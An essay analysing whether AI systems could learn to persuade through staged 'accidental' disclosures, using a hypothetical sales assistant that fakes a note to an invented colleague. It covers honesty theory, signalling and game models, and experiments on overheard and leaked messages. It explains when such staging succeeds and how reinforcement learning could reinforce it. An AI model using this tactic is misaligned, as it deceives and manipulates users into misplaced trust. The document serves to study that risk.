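# Could AI systems learn to steer human beliefs through apparent accidental disclosures?

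## What counts as an apparent accidental disclosure

An apparent accidental disclosure is information that reaches an audience in a way that looks unintended, whether or not it was. It can be an email sent to the wrong address, a folder left on a train, or a story that an unnamed official passes to a newspaper. People often believe such messages more readily than the same words in a press release, and governments, armies and hackers have long exploited this. A newer question is whether AI systems trained to persuade could learn to exploit it too.

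In a hypothetical case, a shopper on a retailer's website is talking to an AI sales assistant and cannot decide whether to buy a pair of headphones. The assistant then posts a note in the chat that appears to be meant for a colleague in the stockroom, reporting that this pair has the lowest return rate in the range and asking why nobody advertises it. It then apologises and asks the shopper to ignore the note. The return rate is correct, but there is no colleague, and the assistant wrote the note for the shopper to read.

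The shopper might have given the same figure little weight if it had appeared in the product description. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the headphones will last three years. Reading the figure in the product description would raise her estimate to 55 per cent, while reading it in the stray note raises it to 65. A belief shift is the change in a receiver's stated probability for a claim. The credibility bonus is the extra belief shift that a message produces because it seems unintended, compared with the same message stated openly. In this made-up example, the bonus is ten percentage points.

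### Who intended it, and is it true?

Most of the vocabulary comes from politics and journalism, where people use it loosely. A leak is a disclosure of confidential information through an unofficial channel. It is a true leak if nobody in charge authorised it, even if its contents are false. A plant is an authorised disclosure presented as a leak, and the legal scholar David Pozen calls partly authorised cases "pleaks". A trial balloon is a proposal that officials release unofficially to see how people react before anyone commits to it. A strategic indiscretion is a deliberate remark that the speaker makes look careless. Feigned candour is the broadest term, covering any openness, confession or carelessness that someone displays in order to be believed. It doesn't require a leak. For example, a car salesman feigns candour when he volunteers a small fault in the gearbox to seem honest about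 the engine.

Two questions help distinguish these: did the people who control the information intend the disclosure, and is its content true? The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Did those in control intend it? | With true content | With false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accident | No | An email with the right sales figures goes to a rival | The same email, with a typing error in the figures |
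| True leak | No, though the leaker did | A clerk copies a genuine memo for a reporter | A clerk passes on a memo whose author had the facts wrong |
| Plant | Yes | A minister's aide "leaks" the real budget figure | The aide "leaks" a figure nobody has proposed |
| Trial balloon | Yes, while keeping room to deny it | The cabinet really is weighing the tax | The cabinet wants a different tax to look mild |
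| Strategic indiscretion | Yes | A diplomat "lets slip" a real limit | The limit is a bluff |
| Feigned candour | Yes | The gearbox fault exists | The salesman made up a harmless fault |

The first question is almost enough on its own to sort the cases. Disclosures in every row can be true or false, so we can't tell whether a disclosure was staged by finding out that it was accurate.

The first question must also specify whose intention counts. When a clerk copies a memo, the clerk intends the disclosure but the ministry does not. In the headphones example, the intention could belong to at least the retailer, the company that trained the model or the model itself, and philosophers disagree about whether a model intends anything at all. One way to avoid the problem is to define deception by its effects. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), does this with a definition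 grounded in the study of animal signals. It counts a signal as deceptive if it meets three conditions: the receiver's resulting action brings the sender an actual or potential gain; the action is a reasonable response to what the receiver now believes; and that belief differs from the sender's own, even if it happens to be true.

The stray note meets all three conditions. The shopper buys, which is what the assistant's objective rewards. Buying makes sense if a sales assistant has let slip an internal figure. And she believes that a colleague exists, but nothing in the assistant's records corresponds to one. If a software fault had really sent her somebody else's message, the sale would have been just as welcome to the retailer, but her belief about where the note came from would have been correct. In a less clear case, a fault could start as a real one and then persist through training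 because it sells headphones. No one planned it, but "accident" no longer seems the right word. Chen and colleagues ask whether signals systematically produce false beliefs that benefit the sender, which at least directs attention to the pattern across many conversations rather than a single slip.

### Deceiving with true content

The shopper is wrong about where the note came from, but the note's content can be entirely accurate. Intelligence services have long known that accurate content can deceive. *Active Measures* (2020), a history of disinformation, reports that Ladislav Bittman, a former Czechoslovak intelligence officer, learned to mix accurate details with forged ones because disinformation must "at least partially respond to reality, or at least accepted views." Stolen documents may need no forgery, and Bittman said that leaking them had been standard procedure for more than half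 a century.

Whether a disclosure of that kind is dishonest when every sentence in it is true depends on what honesty means. On a common view in AI research, honesty means saying what one believes, so the stray note would count as honest. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that this view is too narrow, and they tie honesty to trust. On their account, an act is honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the actor to cooperate in whatever they are doing together, and dishonest insofar as it gives objective reasons for distrust. Objective reasons are those that a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would take into account in advising the person, regardless of how much the person ends up trusting the actor.

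Their account of speech builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle, under which speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. Grice divided this into maxims: speakers should say what is true and well supported, say enough but not too much, be relevant, and be clear. A speaker can follow the maxim about truth while breaking another. In an old story that Nejati-Mehr and colleagues retell, persecutors rowing after St Athanasius meet him on the river and ask where the traitor Athanasius is. He replies, "Not far away," and rows on. His answer is true, but it misleads them, either by telling them less than they needed or by exploiting an ambiguity.

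The headphones note is harder to catch this way. It is clear and relevant, and it contains just what an undecided buyer would want to know, so it looks rather cooperative as a contribution to a conversation about headphones. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' account of "complex acts" does catch it. They introduce the idea through a character named Malevolent Melanie, who plans to steal all of her victim's money and is helpful and conversationally cooperative until the victim trusts her. Each act on its own gives some reason for trust. But each is also a step in a plan to exploit that trust, and described that way it gives reason for distrust. They draw on Elizabeth Anscombe, who pointed out that a man moving a pump handle up and down may also be pumping water and poisoning a household. If he knows about the poison, he cannot defend himself by saying that he was only moving a handle.

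A truthful remark by someone with bad or hidden plans is not always dishonest in this way. In their counterexample, a person who cannot lie convincingly answers a murderer at the door truthfully while planning to run away. The answers don't help the escape, so they remain honest. The test is whether the cooperative act is a means to the uncooperative end.

The note fails that test because its misdirection serves only to win belief that an open statement would not have won. The case is milder than Melanie's, since she steals and the assistant leaves the shopper with a true belief and a decent pair of headphones, but the note still fails. A bystander who knew everything would tell the shopper that the figure is right, but also that this assistant invents colleagues when it wants her to believe something, so she had better check the next figure herself. The note has made her trust the assistant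 more, even though she now has less reason to. Since honesty comes in degrees on this account, a staged note with a true figure can be less dishonest than one with a false figure, much as Athanasius was less dishonest than an outright liar.

The account also makes honesty depend on the audience, so it fits disclosures that are officially addressed to one audience but really meant for another. In another of the paper's examples, Moritz tells two friends to meet at 16.15 because one of them is always fifteen minutes late. The punctual friend knows about the trick and understands 16.30, so the same statement is honest to him and dishonest to the latecomer. Similarly, the official and the reporter behind a trial balloon may both understand what is going on, while the newspaper's readers take the story for a breach of secrecy.

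Nejati-Mehr and colleagues hold that the concept of honesty applies only to systems that it is apt to treat as persons, and they take no position on whether an AI system could ever be one. They distinguish trust from mere reliance. One relies on an alarm clock and is annoyed when it fails, but it cannot betray anybody. If the sales assistant is a tool, calling it dishonest is a mistake, although a retailer who set it up to stage notes would still be dishonest. The effects-based definition has no such restriction, and it is probably the more useful of the two for deciding whether a staged disclosure has misled someone.

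### Impressions given and given off

None of this explains why going astray would make a note more persuasive. The classic starting point is a distinction from sociologist Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959). People "give" impressions through words and other symbols they openly use to inform others. They "give off" impressions through everything else that others take as evidence of what they are like, assuming that the behaviour had some purpose other than informing anyone. People can mislead in both ways. Goffman called the first deceit and the second feigning.

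Observers use what people give off to check what they give. In one of Goffman's examples, from his fieldwork in Shetland, a crofter's wife served local dishes to a visitor from the mainland. While she listened politely to him say how much he liked them, she watched how fast he lifted his fork to his mouth. She also studied people's faces while they looked at an acquaintance who was busy talking to a third person, because people relax their expressions when nobody seems to be watching them. The check works because the person being observed is presumably aware of only one of the two streams of communication.

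People who know that others look for unguarded behaviour can fake it. Shetlanders liked to watch through the window as a neighbour walked up to the cottage and put on a sociable expression just before reaching the door. Some neighbours realised this and put on the expression while they were still far from the house. Goffman called such efforts "calculated unintentionality", which would also be a good definition of a staged disclosure. He noted that a person can gain a great deal this way because observers are relatively unsuspicious of behaviour that seems unguided. He saw this as the start of a potentially endless game of concealment, discovery and false revelation, but suggested that the observer tends to stay ahead because people are better at seeing through a performance than at controlling their own conduct.

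That last suggestion may not carry over to machines, because it seems to rest on people having bodies with too many moving parts to control at once. A chat assistant has no body to watch, and the shopper receives its slip and apology as text from the same source as the sales pitch. She may have no separate signal to check them against.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, applied Goffman's idea to international politics in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which separates signals from indices. A signal, such as a promise or a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from an understanding between sender and receiver, and a liar can send one as easily as anyone else. An index is something observers treat as evidence in itself, because they believe it is tied to what the actor can do or intends to do and that the actor can't adjust it for show. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the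 Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of Jervis and his work, describes signals as coming "on the cheap" and indices as too costly, or too integral to the actor, to fake. Cost doesn't explain the headphones example, because a stray note costs nothing to write. The shopper treats the note as an index because she believes the assistant did not choose to show it to her, so a staged disclosure is a signal that its receiver mistakes for an index.

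### Four links between the tactic and an AI danger

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages or using tools. Agents may have real colleagues, inboxes and files, so they could really send something to the wrong person. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes a behaviour more frequent when it earns reward. If the reward is a completed sale, training can strengthen whatever tends to precede sales, including behaviour no engineer thought of. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Some products show it to users, who may take it for private thought.

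For the danger to be real, four things must hold together:

1. The system has a channel that looks private to the person reading it.
2. People give that channel extra credit, so that the credibility bonus is above zero when the source is an AI system and not just when it is a human being.
3. Training or instruction leads the system to use the channel for persuasion.
4. Audiences do not discount what they find there enough. How much they ought to discount depends on the staged share, the fraction of apparently accidental disclosures that are in fact deliberate.

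No published study appears to test the whole chain, and evidence for one link can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others. An experiment in which people overhear a conversation can help show whether they give more credit to information that seems to be disclosed by accident, but if the speakers were human, the result applies to AI only by analogy. Cold War forgeries show that organisations will use the tactic, but they are not evidence of what RL does to a language model.

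The links also affect one another. RL can strengthen staged slips only where slips earn more reward than plain statements, so a large credibility bonus makes training more likely to find the tactic. Heavy use then raises the share of slips that are staged, and if audiences notice, the bonus shrinks and the tactic stops earning extra reward. How quickly that would happen with AI systems is unknown. Instructed staging depends less on the bonus, because a retailer can order an assistant to stage notes before anyone has measured whether they work.

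## Why a message seems truer when it was not meant for us

People can have good reason to give more credit to words addressed to someone else. During the technology-stock bubble of 1999 to 2001, Henry Blodget, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, rated shares for the public from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). He gave LifeMinders, an online marketing firm, a short-term rating of 2 and a long-term rating of 1 while the bank was pursuing the firm's business. The share price then fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against him, Blodget kept the rating but emailed fellow analysts that he couldn't believe how bad the stock was. The economist Vincent Crawford uses the episode in *Deceived while Rational?* (2019) to introduce the problem of communication between people whose interests differ.

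An investor who saw both messages would believe the email over the rating. Blodget published the rating to influence investors, and the bank gained from a high one, so he would probably have rated the firm highly even if it was bad. She therefore learns little about the firm from the rating. The email went to colleagues, and he had no obvious reason to criticize the stock to them unless he thought it was bad. This reasoning holds only if he didn't expect investors to read the email. If he did, she would have to ask what he wanted them to think.

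Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, whether accidental or deliberate. People seem to discount advice from interested speakers with some skill. In an experiment reported in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 adults in the United States each judged recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended the card and would earn a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Across the three versions, participants thought less of the recommended option as the speaker's incentive rose, but the incentive mattered less when the speaker cared about them. Their average answers closely tracked a Bayesian model in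 which a large incentive "explains away" the recommendation, with correlations of 0.94 or more in each version. None of the scenarios involved an accidental disclosure, so the experiment supports the claim that people discount interested advice, but it did not test whether they stop doing so when the speaker seems unaware of them.

### Unwilling to tell the truth, or unable to know it

A listener can doubt a speaker's honesty or knowledge. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment on these doubts by the psychologists Wendy Wood, Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. They call it a reporting bias when listeners expect that something has made the speaker unwilling to give an accurate account, and a knowledge bias when listeners expect the speaker's picture of the facts to be wrong.

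Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal, at some financial risk, or change gradually and perhaps ruin the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the overhaul. Some participants learned that his audience was environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism, so they expected him to say what it wanted to hear. When he did, they judged him insincere and found him unpersuasive. Others learned that he used to work with environmental interests. They judged him sincere but thought his background had skewed his view, and he persuaded them less than a candidate with a background in industry who gave the same speech.

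Wood connects these results to two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Under the discounting principle, people are less confident that the facts caused a statement when it has another plausible cause, such as a friendly crowd. Under the augmentation principle, a statement is stronger evidence when the speaker made it despite pressure not to. An apparent accident works mainly by reducing discounting, because it seems to remove the audience and with it one reason for saying something other than the truth. Blodget's email may also have gained credibility through augmentation, since it went against the bank's interest.

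Accidental disclosure does not reduce knowledge bias. Blodget could have been wrong about LifeMinders even when emailing colleagues. An accident also leaves some reporting bias in place. If a regional manager inflates sales figures in a report to head office, the figures are still false when the report reaches a journalist by mistake. The journalist can rule out that the manager was trying to deceive her, but he may still have been trying to deceive head office.

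### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much difference the discount can make. All the numbers here are invented. A reader starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false, so her prior is 0.5. An interested party openly asserts the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. After hearing the assertion, her belief should be:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

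The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the assertion is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Now suppose she comes across a genuine slip, which supports the claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Slips are equally common in both cases, so she learns only from the slip's content. The likelihood ratio is 9, and her belief rises to 0.90. The credibility bonus is 30 percentage points.

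The remaining 0.1 stands for honest error. If the person who slipped were badly informed and supported a false claim half the time, even a genuine slip would raise her belief only to 0.64.

Some slips are staged. Let q be the staged share, and assume that a staged slip always supports the claim. If the claim is true, a slip supports it with probability 0.9(1 − q) + q. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.1(1 − q) + q. Dividing the first expression by the second gives:

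likelihood ratio = (0.9 + 0.1q) / (0.1 + 0.9q)

| Staged share q | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the slip | Credibility bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 30 points |
| 0.05 | 6.2 | 0.86 | 26 points |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 17 points |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 3 points |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 | none |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.54 | minus 6 points |

When the staged share, q, is above 0.6, the reader should trust an apparent slip less than a plain statement. If she thinks q is 0.05 when it is really 0.5, she believes the claim at 0.86 instead of 0.63, and nearly all the extra trust she gives the slip over a plain statement is mistaken. This mistake is easy to make because a successful staged slip looks just like a genuine one, and she rarely finds out which she has seen. Staged slips also make up a larger share of the slips that support the claim than of all slips, because they always support it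 and genuine ones often don't. At q = 0.5, two thirds of the supporting slips are staged.

The more she trusts the source's open statements, the smaller the share of staged slips needed to remove the bonus. If the source asserted false claims with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, an open statement would bring her belief to 0.75, and the bonus would be gone once 23 per cent of slips were staged. If the source's open statements were worthless as evidence, a slip would keep some advantage until every slip was staged. A source therefore gains most from staging slips when nobody believes what it says openly. The formula also assumes that people stage slips as often for true claims as for false ones. If they stage more for false claims, perhaps because true ones have better open evidence behind them, her belief should be lower than the table shows.

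### What a strategic listener would believe

So far q has been fixed, but people who stage slips can respond to how readers treat those slips. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of their models of direct communication into two kinds. In one, listeners can verify claims, so speakers may withhold information but cannot lie. In the other, known as cheap talk, listeners cannot verify anything and speakers lose nothing directly by lying. A stray note that takes seconds to write is close to cheap talk.

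*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk between a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. The receiver understands the sender's incentives and draws correct conclusions from them. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth. The sender can convey more information when the two parties' interests are closer.

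For example, suppose that a shop assistant knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The customer wants to act on the true value, the assistant wants her to act as if it were 0.1 higher, and each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between her action and the one they want. The assistant can credibly tell her only whether quality is above or below 0.3. She then acts on 0.65 or 0.15, the midpoints of the two ranges. At exactly 0.3, the assistant wants her to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so the assistant gains nothing by misreporting which side of 0.3 the quality is on. If the assistant instead wants her to act as if quality were 0.25 higher, she ignores everything the assistant says. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that when interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium has the same payoffs as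 this "babbling".

In this model, presenting a message as an accident does not by itself make it more credible. If the customer knew that the assistant chose all of its slips, a slip would be one more unverifiable claim from an interested party. Staged accidents can gain extra credibility only where real accidents also happen, which is part of why genuine leaks keep planted ones believable.

Whether private talk deserves more credit than public talk depends on who the private listener is. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender who knows which of two states the world is in and two receivers who each want to match their action to it. The sender may gain or lose when a receiver acts correctly, and the amount can differ by receiver and by state. In private, he can be credible to the first receiver only if her acting correctly would not make him worse off in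 either state. In public, he must tell both receivers the same thing, so his credibility depends on whether his gains and losses from both acting correctly add up to zero or more in each state.

In an invented case, an engineer knows whether a product is sound or faulty. He gains 2 if his colleagues know the truth, whichever it is. He gains 3 if customers know that a sound product is sound, and loses 3 if they know that a faulty one is faulty. He therefore tells his colleagues the truth in private. But admitting a fault publicly would give him 2 − 3 = −1, so he would call every product sound, and nobody could learn anything from his public announcements. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and they suggest that a letter of recommendation may be less honest when its subject is going to read it. A customer who intercepts the engineer's private note to his colleagues learns something he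 could not credibly have told her. But if he wrote the note knowing she would see it, admitting a fault would again give him −1, so he has the same reason to call a faulty product sound as he does in public, even though she thinks the note was private.

A private message can also be less credible than a public one. A firm wants bond raters to think it is doing well and its union to think it is doing badly, so neither should believe what it says in private. Its public statements may be credible, because a lie that helped it with one audience would hurt it with the other. Someone who obtained the firm's confidential letter to a bond rater would therefore have less reliable evidence than a press release. The results change when a speaker can prove what he says. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that such a speaker may reveal everything in private but not in public, and that the firm's pattern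 of being credible only in public disappears.

Farrell and Gibbons assume that everybody knows who is listening, and they leave open what a listener should infer when someone tells her privately what he could have said in public. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) allow for hidden listeners in a model of espionage, where the target becomes more likely to send truthful messages as it grows less suspicious that a spy is listening. The spy therefore has reason to wait before acting on what it hears, because acting boldly would reveal its presence. An overheard message is informative because the speaker is confident that nobody is listening, which is not true of someone who stages a slip.

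None of these models includes a staged accident, but the worked example can be extended to include one. Suppose that staging a slip has no downside and that an open assertion always produces a belief of 0.60. As long as slips produce a higher belief than that, interested parties do better by staging slips than by speaking openly. If there are enough of these parties, the staged share of slips rises to 0.6, at which point a slip produces no more belief than an open assertion, though staged slips remain. If staging has a downside, such as the risk of getting caught, and the parties weigh it as equal to ten points of belief, they stop when a third of slips are staged. Belief after a slip is then 0.70, still ten points higher than after an open assertion.

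Staged accidents can therefore persist even when readers know exactly how common they are. These readers are right on average, but they still assign a probability of 0.70 to a false claim whenever a staged slip supports it. Staging also harms people whose slips are genuine, because readers would otherwise have assigned their claims a probability of 0.90.

### Readers who stop a step short

Real readers may not know q, or may not think about it. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models deception when some players follow rules of thumb instead of being fully strategic. The simplest take messages at face value, the next respond to people who do that, and so on for a few steps. The paper's example is the Allies' decision in 1944 to feint at Calais and land in Normandy. The two sides' interests were opposed, so in a standard equilibrium, where everyone is fully strategic, the Germans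 would have ignored the fake army in the Thames Estuary. In Crawford's model, messages also make no difference to the outcome if fully strategic players are common. If they are rare, a strategic sender chooses the message that deceives the most common kind of receiver. Strategic receivers know how common each kind of player is, but they can still lose to a strategic sender because their best choice is the one that works against the senders they usually meet.

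The same change has a large effect on the worked example. Suppose that some readers always assume that 5 per cent of slips are staged, while the rest know the real share. Once the first group makes up about 28 per cent of the audience, a staged slip produces a higher average belief than an open assertion, even if every slip is staged. The tactic can therefore work when most readers know the real share.

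Experiments suggest that people tend to discount messages from interested senders too little. Crawford's lecture describes one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver earned most by matching the true number. In one condition, the sender earned most if the receiver chose a number two higher. The only equilibria in that condition were "babbling" ones, in which the receiver ignores the message and picks 3. Senders exaggerated, but their messages still carried some information, and receivers relied on them more than the senders' honesty justified. These messages came openly from someone with a known motive. An apparent slip hides the motive, so people might discount it even less, but this experiment did not test that.

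A person who stages a slip exploits the listener's reasoning about motives. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of vigilance in language models, cites research suggesting that people handle ordinary incentives much as a Bayesian would but lack vigilance towards speakers who anticipate their inferences. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) offers some contrary evidence. In its model, listeners infer a speaker's bias from what he says, and a speaker who knows this can try to look unbiased. The model fit participants' judgements better when it allowed for people who reason one level further, so some people may do so.

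Others may not reason about the speaker at all. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave students a text by a likeable or unlikeable university administrator that contained either two arguments or six. Students who expected to discuss the topic later responded only to the number of arguments, while those who expected to discuss something else responded only to how likeable the administrator was. "I wasn't supposed to see this" could be a similar shortcut, although Chaiken did not test it. If so, the bonus would be largest when little is at stake, as with a pair of headphones. The shortcut doesn't involve estimating q, so it would not weaken just because staging had become common. Readers would stop using it only after they had caught enough staged slips.

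## Experiments on overheard, secret and leaked messages

Since at least the early 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people are more likely to believe what they overhear. In *The Effectiveness of "Overheard" Persuasive Communications* (1962), Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger took groups of Stanford students on a tour of a social psychology laboratory. At the observation room, the students tried "blind listening", supposedly a common technique for analysing how groups behave. They learned that experimenters rarely needed the room, so graduate students used it as a lounge. Half of the groups believed that the graduate students in the lounge knew about them, and the other half believed that the graduate students did not know anyone was listening.

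Both groups of students heard the same six-minute tape, in which the speakers discussed the "misconception" that smoking causes lung cancer. The speakers described fictitious studies in which the link disappeared once other factors were controlled for, and suggested that smoking might even benefit people by releasing tension. A week later, in an ordinary class, a different experimenter handed out a "medical survey" that appeared to come from the National Institutes of Health and included four questions about smoking and cancer. Students who had thought the speakers were unaware of them had moved further towards the speakers' view than the others.

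The two groups heard identical words, so only their beliefs about whether the speakers knew they could be heard can explain the difference. The delay and the separate survey also made it harder for students to guess the purpose and give the answers they thought were wanted. The "conversation" was a recording made to persuade them, so the experiment shows, on a small scale, a staged accident moving people towards a false claim. The result can't be converted into a credibility bonus in percentage points, because the survey asked for opinions about smoking, not probabilities. The comparison was also with talk that the speakers knew others could hear, which is not quite the same as telling the students directly.

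Three years later, Brock and Becker (1965), in *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda*, found that overhearing made a message more persuasive to listeners with a stake in the issue only when they already found its position acceptable. The smoking tape fits this pattern, since it was good news for students who smoked.

One possible reason is that an accidental disclosure doesn't remove doubts about the speaker's knowledge, so someone who dislikes the conclusion can still use those doubts to reject it. If Brock and Becker's result holds generally, a staged slip is better at persuading people who already lean towards a claim than at converting opponents. For example, it would work better on a shopper who rather wants the headphones than on one who has already decided against them.

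### Children who overheard a phone call

More recent evidence on overhearing comes from children and suggests the opposite. Lane, Conder and Rottman (2019), in *The Influence of Direct and Overheard Messages on Children's Attitudes toward Novel Social Groups*, invented a people called the Gearoos (or, for some children, the Flurps). In their main experiment, 99 children aged four to nine played a picture-finding game with a researcher. She told a third of the children directly that the Gearoos were really bad people who ate disgusting food, wore weird clothes and spoke an ugly language. Another third overheard her say the same sentences on a phone call, which she took at the table, turned to the side. The rest heard nothing about the Gearoos. A second researcher then asked the children what they thought of the group.

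Among children who had heard nothing, 67 per cent wanted to be friends with a member of the group, compared with 39 per cent of those who overheard the phone call and 21 per cent of those whom the researcher told directly. With only 33 children in each group, the 18-point gap between the two methods could be chance. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from a 4-point larger effect for overhearing to a 40-point larger effect for direct speech. On a rating of the group's goodness from 0 to 1, direct speech lowered the average by 0.39 and overhearing by 0.22, a statistically significant difference. A drawing task, which measured how far from themselves the children drew a group member, showed no difference between the two methods.

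An earlier, smaller experiment by Lane and colleagues had a similar result. They tested 54 children but analysed only 29, because the order of the questions had confused the others. The researcher walked to a corner of the room to take the call, and what she said seems to have had little influence on the children. They may have heard her less clearly, or paid less attention because she seemed to want privacy.

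This result does not clearly contradict Walster and Festinger. The researcher on the phone plainly knew that the child was in the room, so the children had no reason to think she was off her guard. They probably also had little suspicion of her to begin with. If overhearing a message makes it more persuasive by removing suspicion, it should not help when the listener already trusts the speaker, and the listener misses the eye contact and personal address that help people absorb a direct message. Adults can also be trusting, so some may well respond as the children did.

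Overheard claims can have lasting effects. In *Overhearing Children's and Adults' Negative Messages Influences Children's Intergroup Attitudes*, 131 children aged three to nine overheard an adult or another child talk about an unfamiliar group. Two weeks later, those who had heard negative claims still thought worse of the group than those who had not. This is evidence that overhearing persuades, but the experiment had no direct-speech condition, so it doesn't show whether overhearing persuades more than being told directly.

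### Secret documents

People can also find information more credible because it was secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested this in three experiments about US foreign policy in *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In one, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

In another experiment, the researchers used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, and they argued different sides. For each reader, the researchers randomly chose which paper to present as formerly classified and which as always public. Schneier (2013), in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, quotes the researchers as saying that most people thought whichever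 paper had been "classified" was more accurate and better reasoned. Because either paper could carry the label, differences in their quality can't explain the preference.

The remaining experiment used a single National Security Council memo from 1978 about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. The researchers told some people that the memo had been secret, for the council's exclusive use, and was recently declassified, and told others that it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret judged it more useful, important and accurate. They also thought better of the council's decisions based on it, although both groups read about the same decisions. In The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers describe this as a rule of thumb that leads people to inflate the value of information "simply because it is secret."

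"Inflate" may be too strong. A reader might reasonably suppose that officials classify what they consider valuable, that a secret paper can draw on sources a public one can't, or that officials write more frankly for one another than for the public. The last of these is the same reasoning that makes an overheard remark seem credible. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Travers and colleagues do establish that the label changes people's judgement when the text stays the same, at least for fairly obscure questions of foreign policy.

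### Why secrecy and accident are different cues

Nobody in the memo experiment thought the memo had reached them by mistake. The people who believed it had been secret also believed the government had released it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request official records. Secrecy depends on who was allowed to have the information beforehand and accident depends on how it reached the reader, so a message can have either feature without the other.

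| | Reaches the audience openly | Seems to reach it by accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Content was never secret** | A press release | Students overhear a chat about smoking |
| **Content was secret** | The government declassifies a memo | A confidential email goes to the wrong address |

Apparent accidents and secrecy labels also relate to different doubts. An apparent accident can ease doubts about the speaker's motives. A secrecy label suggests that somebody thought the information was worth protecting, but a person who reveals a secret on purpose may still want to mislead.

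People also share secrets deliberately, and often draw attention to doing so. *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!* (2026) analyses more than sixteen years of posts on a Swedish web forum about a rumoured government bunker. Some participants publicly announced that they had sent somebody a private message. In the study's interpretation, these announcements were meant mainly for everyone else, who learned from them that something was being withheld. The study also cites research by Petronio and Bantz (1991), who found that the preface "Don't tell anyone, but …" made people more likely to pass information on. A speaker who uses this preface is disclosing the information deliberately, but the secrecy still makes it seem more valuable.

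Measuring the credibility bonus therefore requires keeping the level of secrecy the same while changing whether the disclosure looks accidental. Otherwise some of the apparent bonus may come from the word "confidential". No published experiment seems to have varied both cues. Leaked documents usually combine them, so experiments on leaks can show their combined effect, but not how much each contributes.

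### Leaks that people believe

The most direct evidence that people find leaks credible is an online experiment in Sorensen (2018), *Leaked emails and American political knowledge*, an undergraduate honours thesis at Stanford. The experiment was prompted by the leaked emails of the 2016 US presidential election. Participants generally perceived leaked emails as more credible than other anonymously sourced political information. A working paper, *Hacking the discourse*, reports the same finding from the same project, so it isn't a replication.

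Sorensen's thesis deserves about as much weight as a pilot study, because it reports a single supervised student experiment, run online, that nobody seems to have repeated. The choice of comparison matters more than the fact that a student ran it. Sorensen compared leaked emails with other information from anonymous sources, not with the same content stated openly. Emails also show a sender, a recipient and somebody's exact words. People might trust that form more than a journalist's summary of what an unnamed official said, even if the sender had published the emails himself. The result is a reason to expect people to trust leaked emails more, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much more.

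### Leaks that damage trust

A larger experiment from Switzerland seems at first to contradict this. *The Damaging Effect of Leaks*, a 2026 preprint, reports a survey of 2,208 people who read a short fictional news story. In the story, a government minister from the Centre Party presented a bill on air pollution limits. The environment office had drafted the bill with scientists, environmental associations or industrial associations, depending on the version.

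The public learned about the outsiders in one of three ways: the minister disclosed their role at a press conference, or a newspaper obtained internal documents through either a freedom of information request or a data leak in the federal administration. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how trustworthy the minister and the drafting process seemed. *Online Appendix for The Damaging Effect of Leaks* reports that, compared with the press conference, a leak lowered trust in the minister by 0.69 points and trust in the process by 0.76. The standard errors imply that each drop is about three tenths of a standard deviation, which is modest but clear. The freedom of information request made almost no difference to either rating.

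That null result helps narrow down the cause. In both newspaper versions, internal documents rather than the minister revealed the outsiders' role, but trust fell only after the leak. Readers may have inferred that the government meant to keep the documents hidden. They may also have blamed it for poor security, since the German and French texts used the ordinary words for a data breach. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

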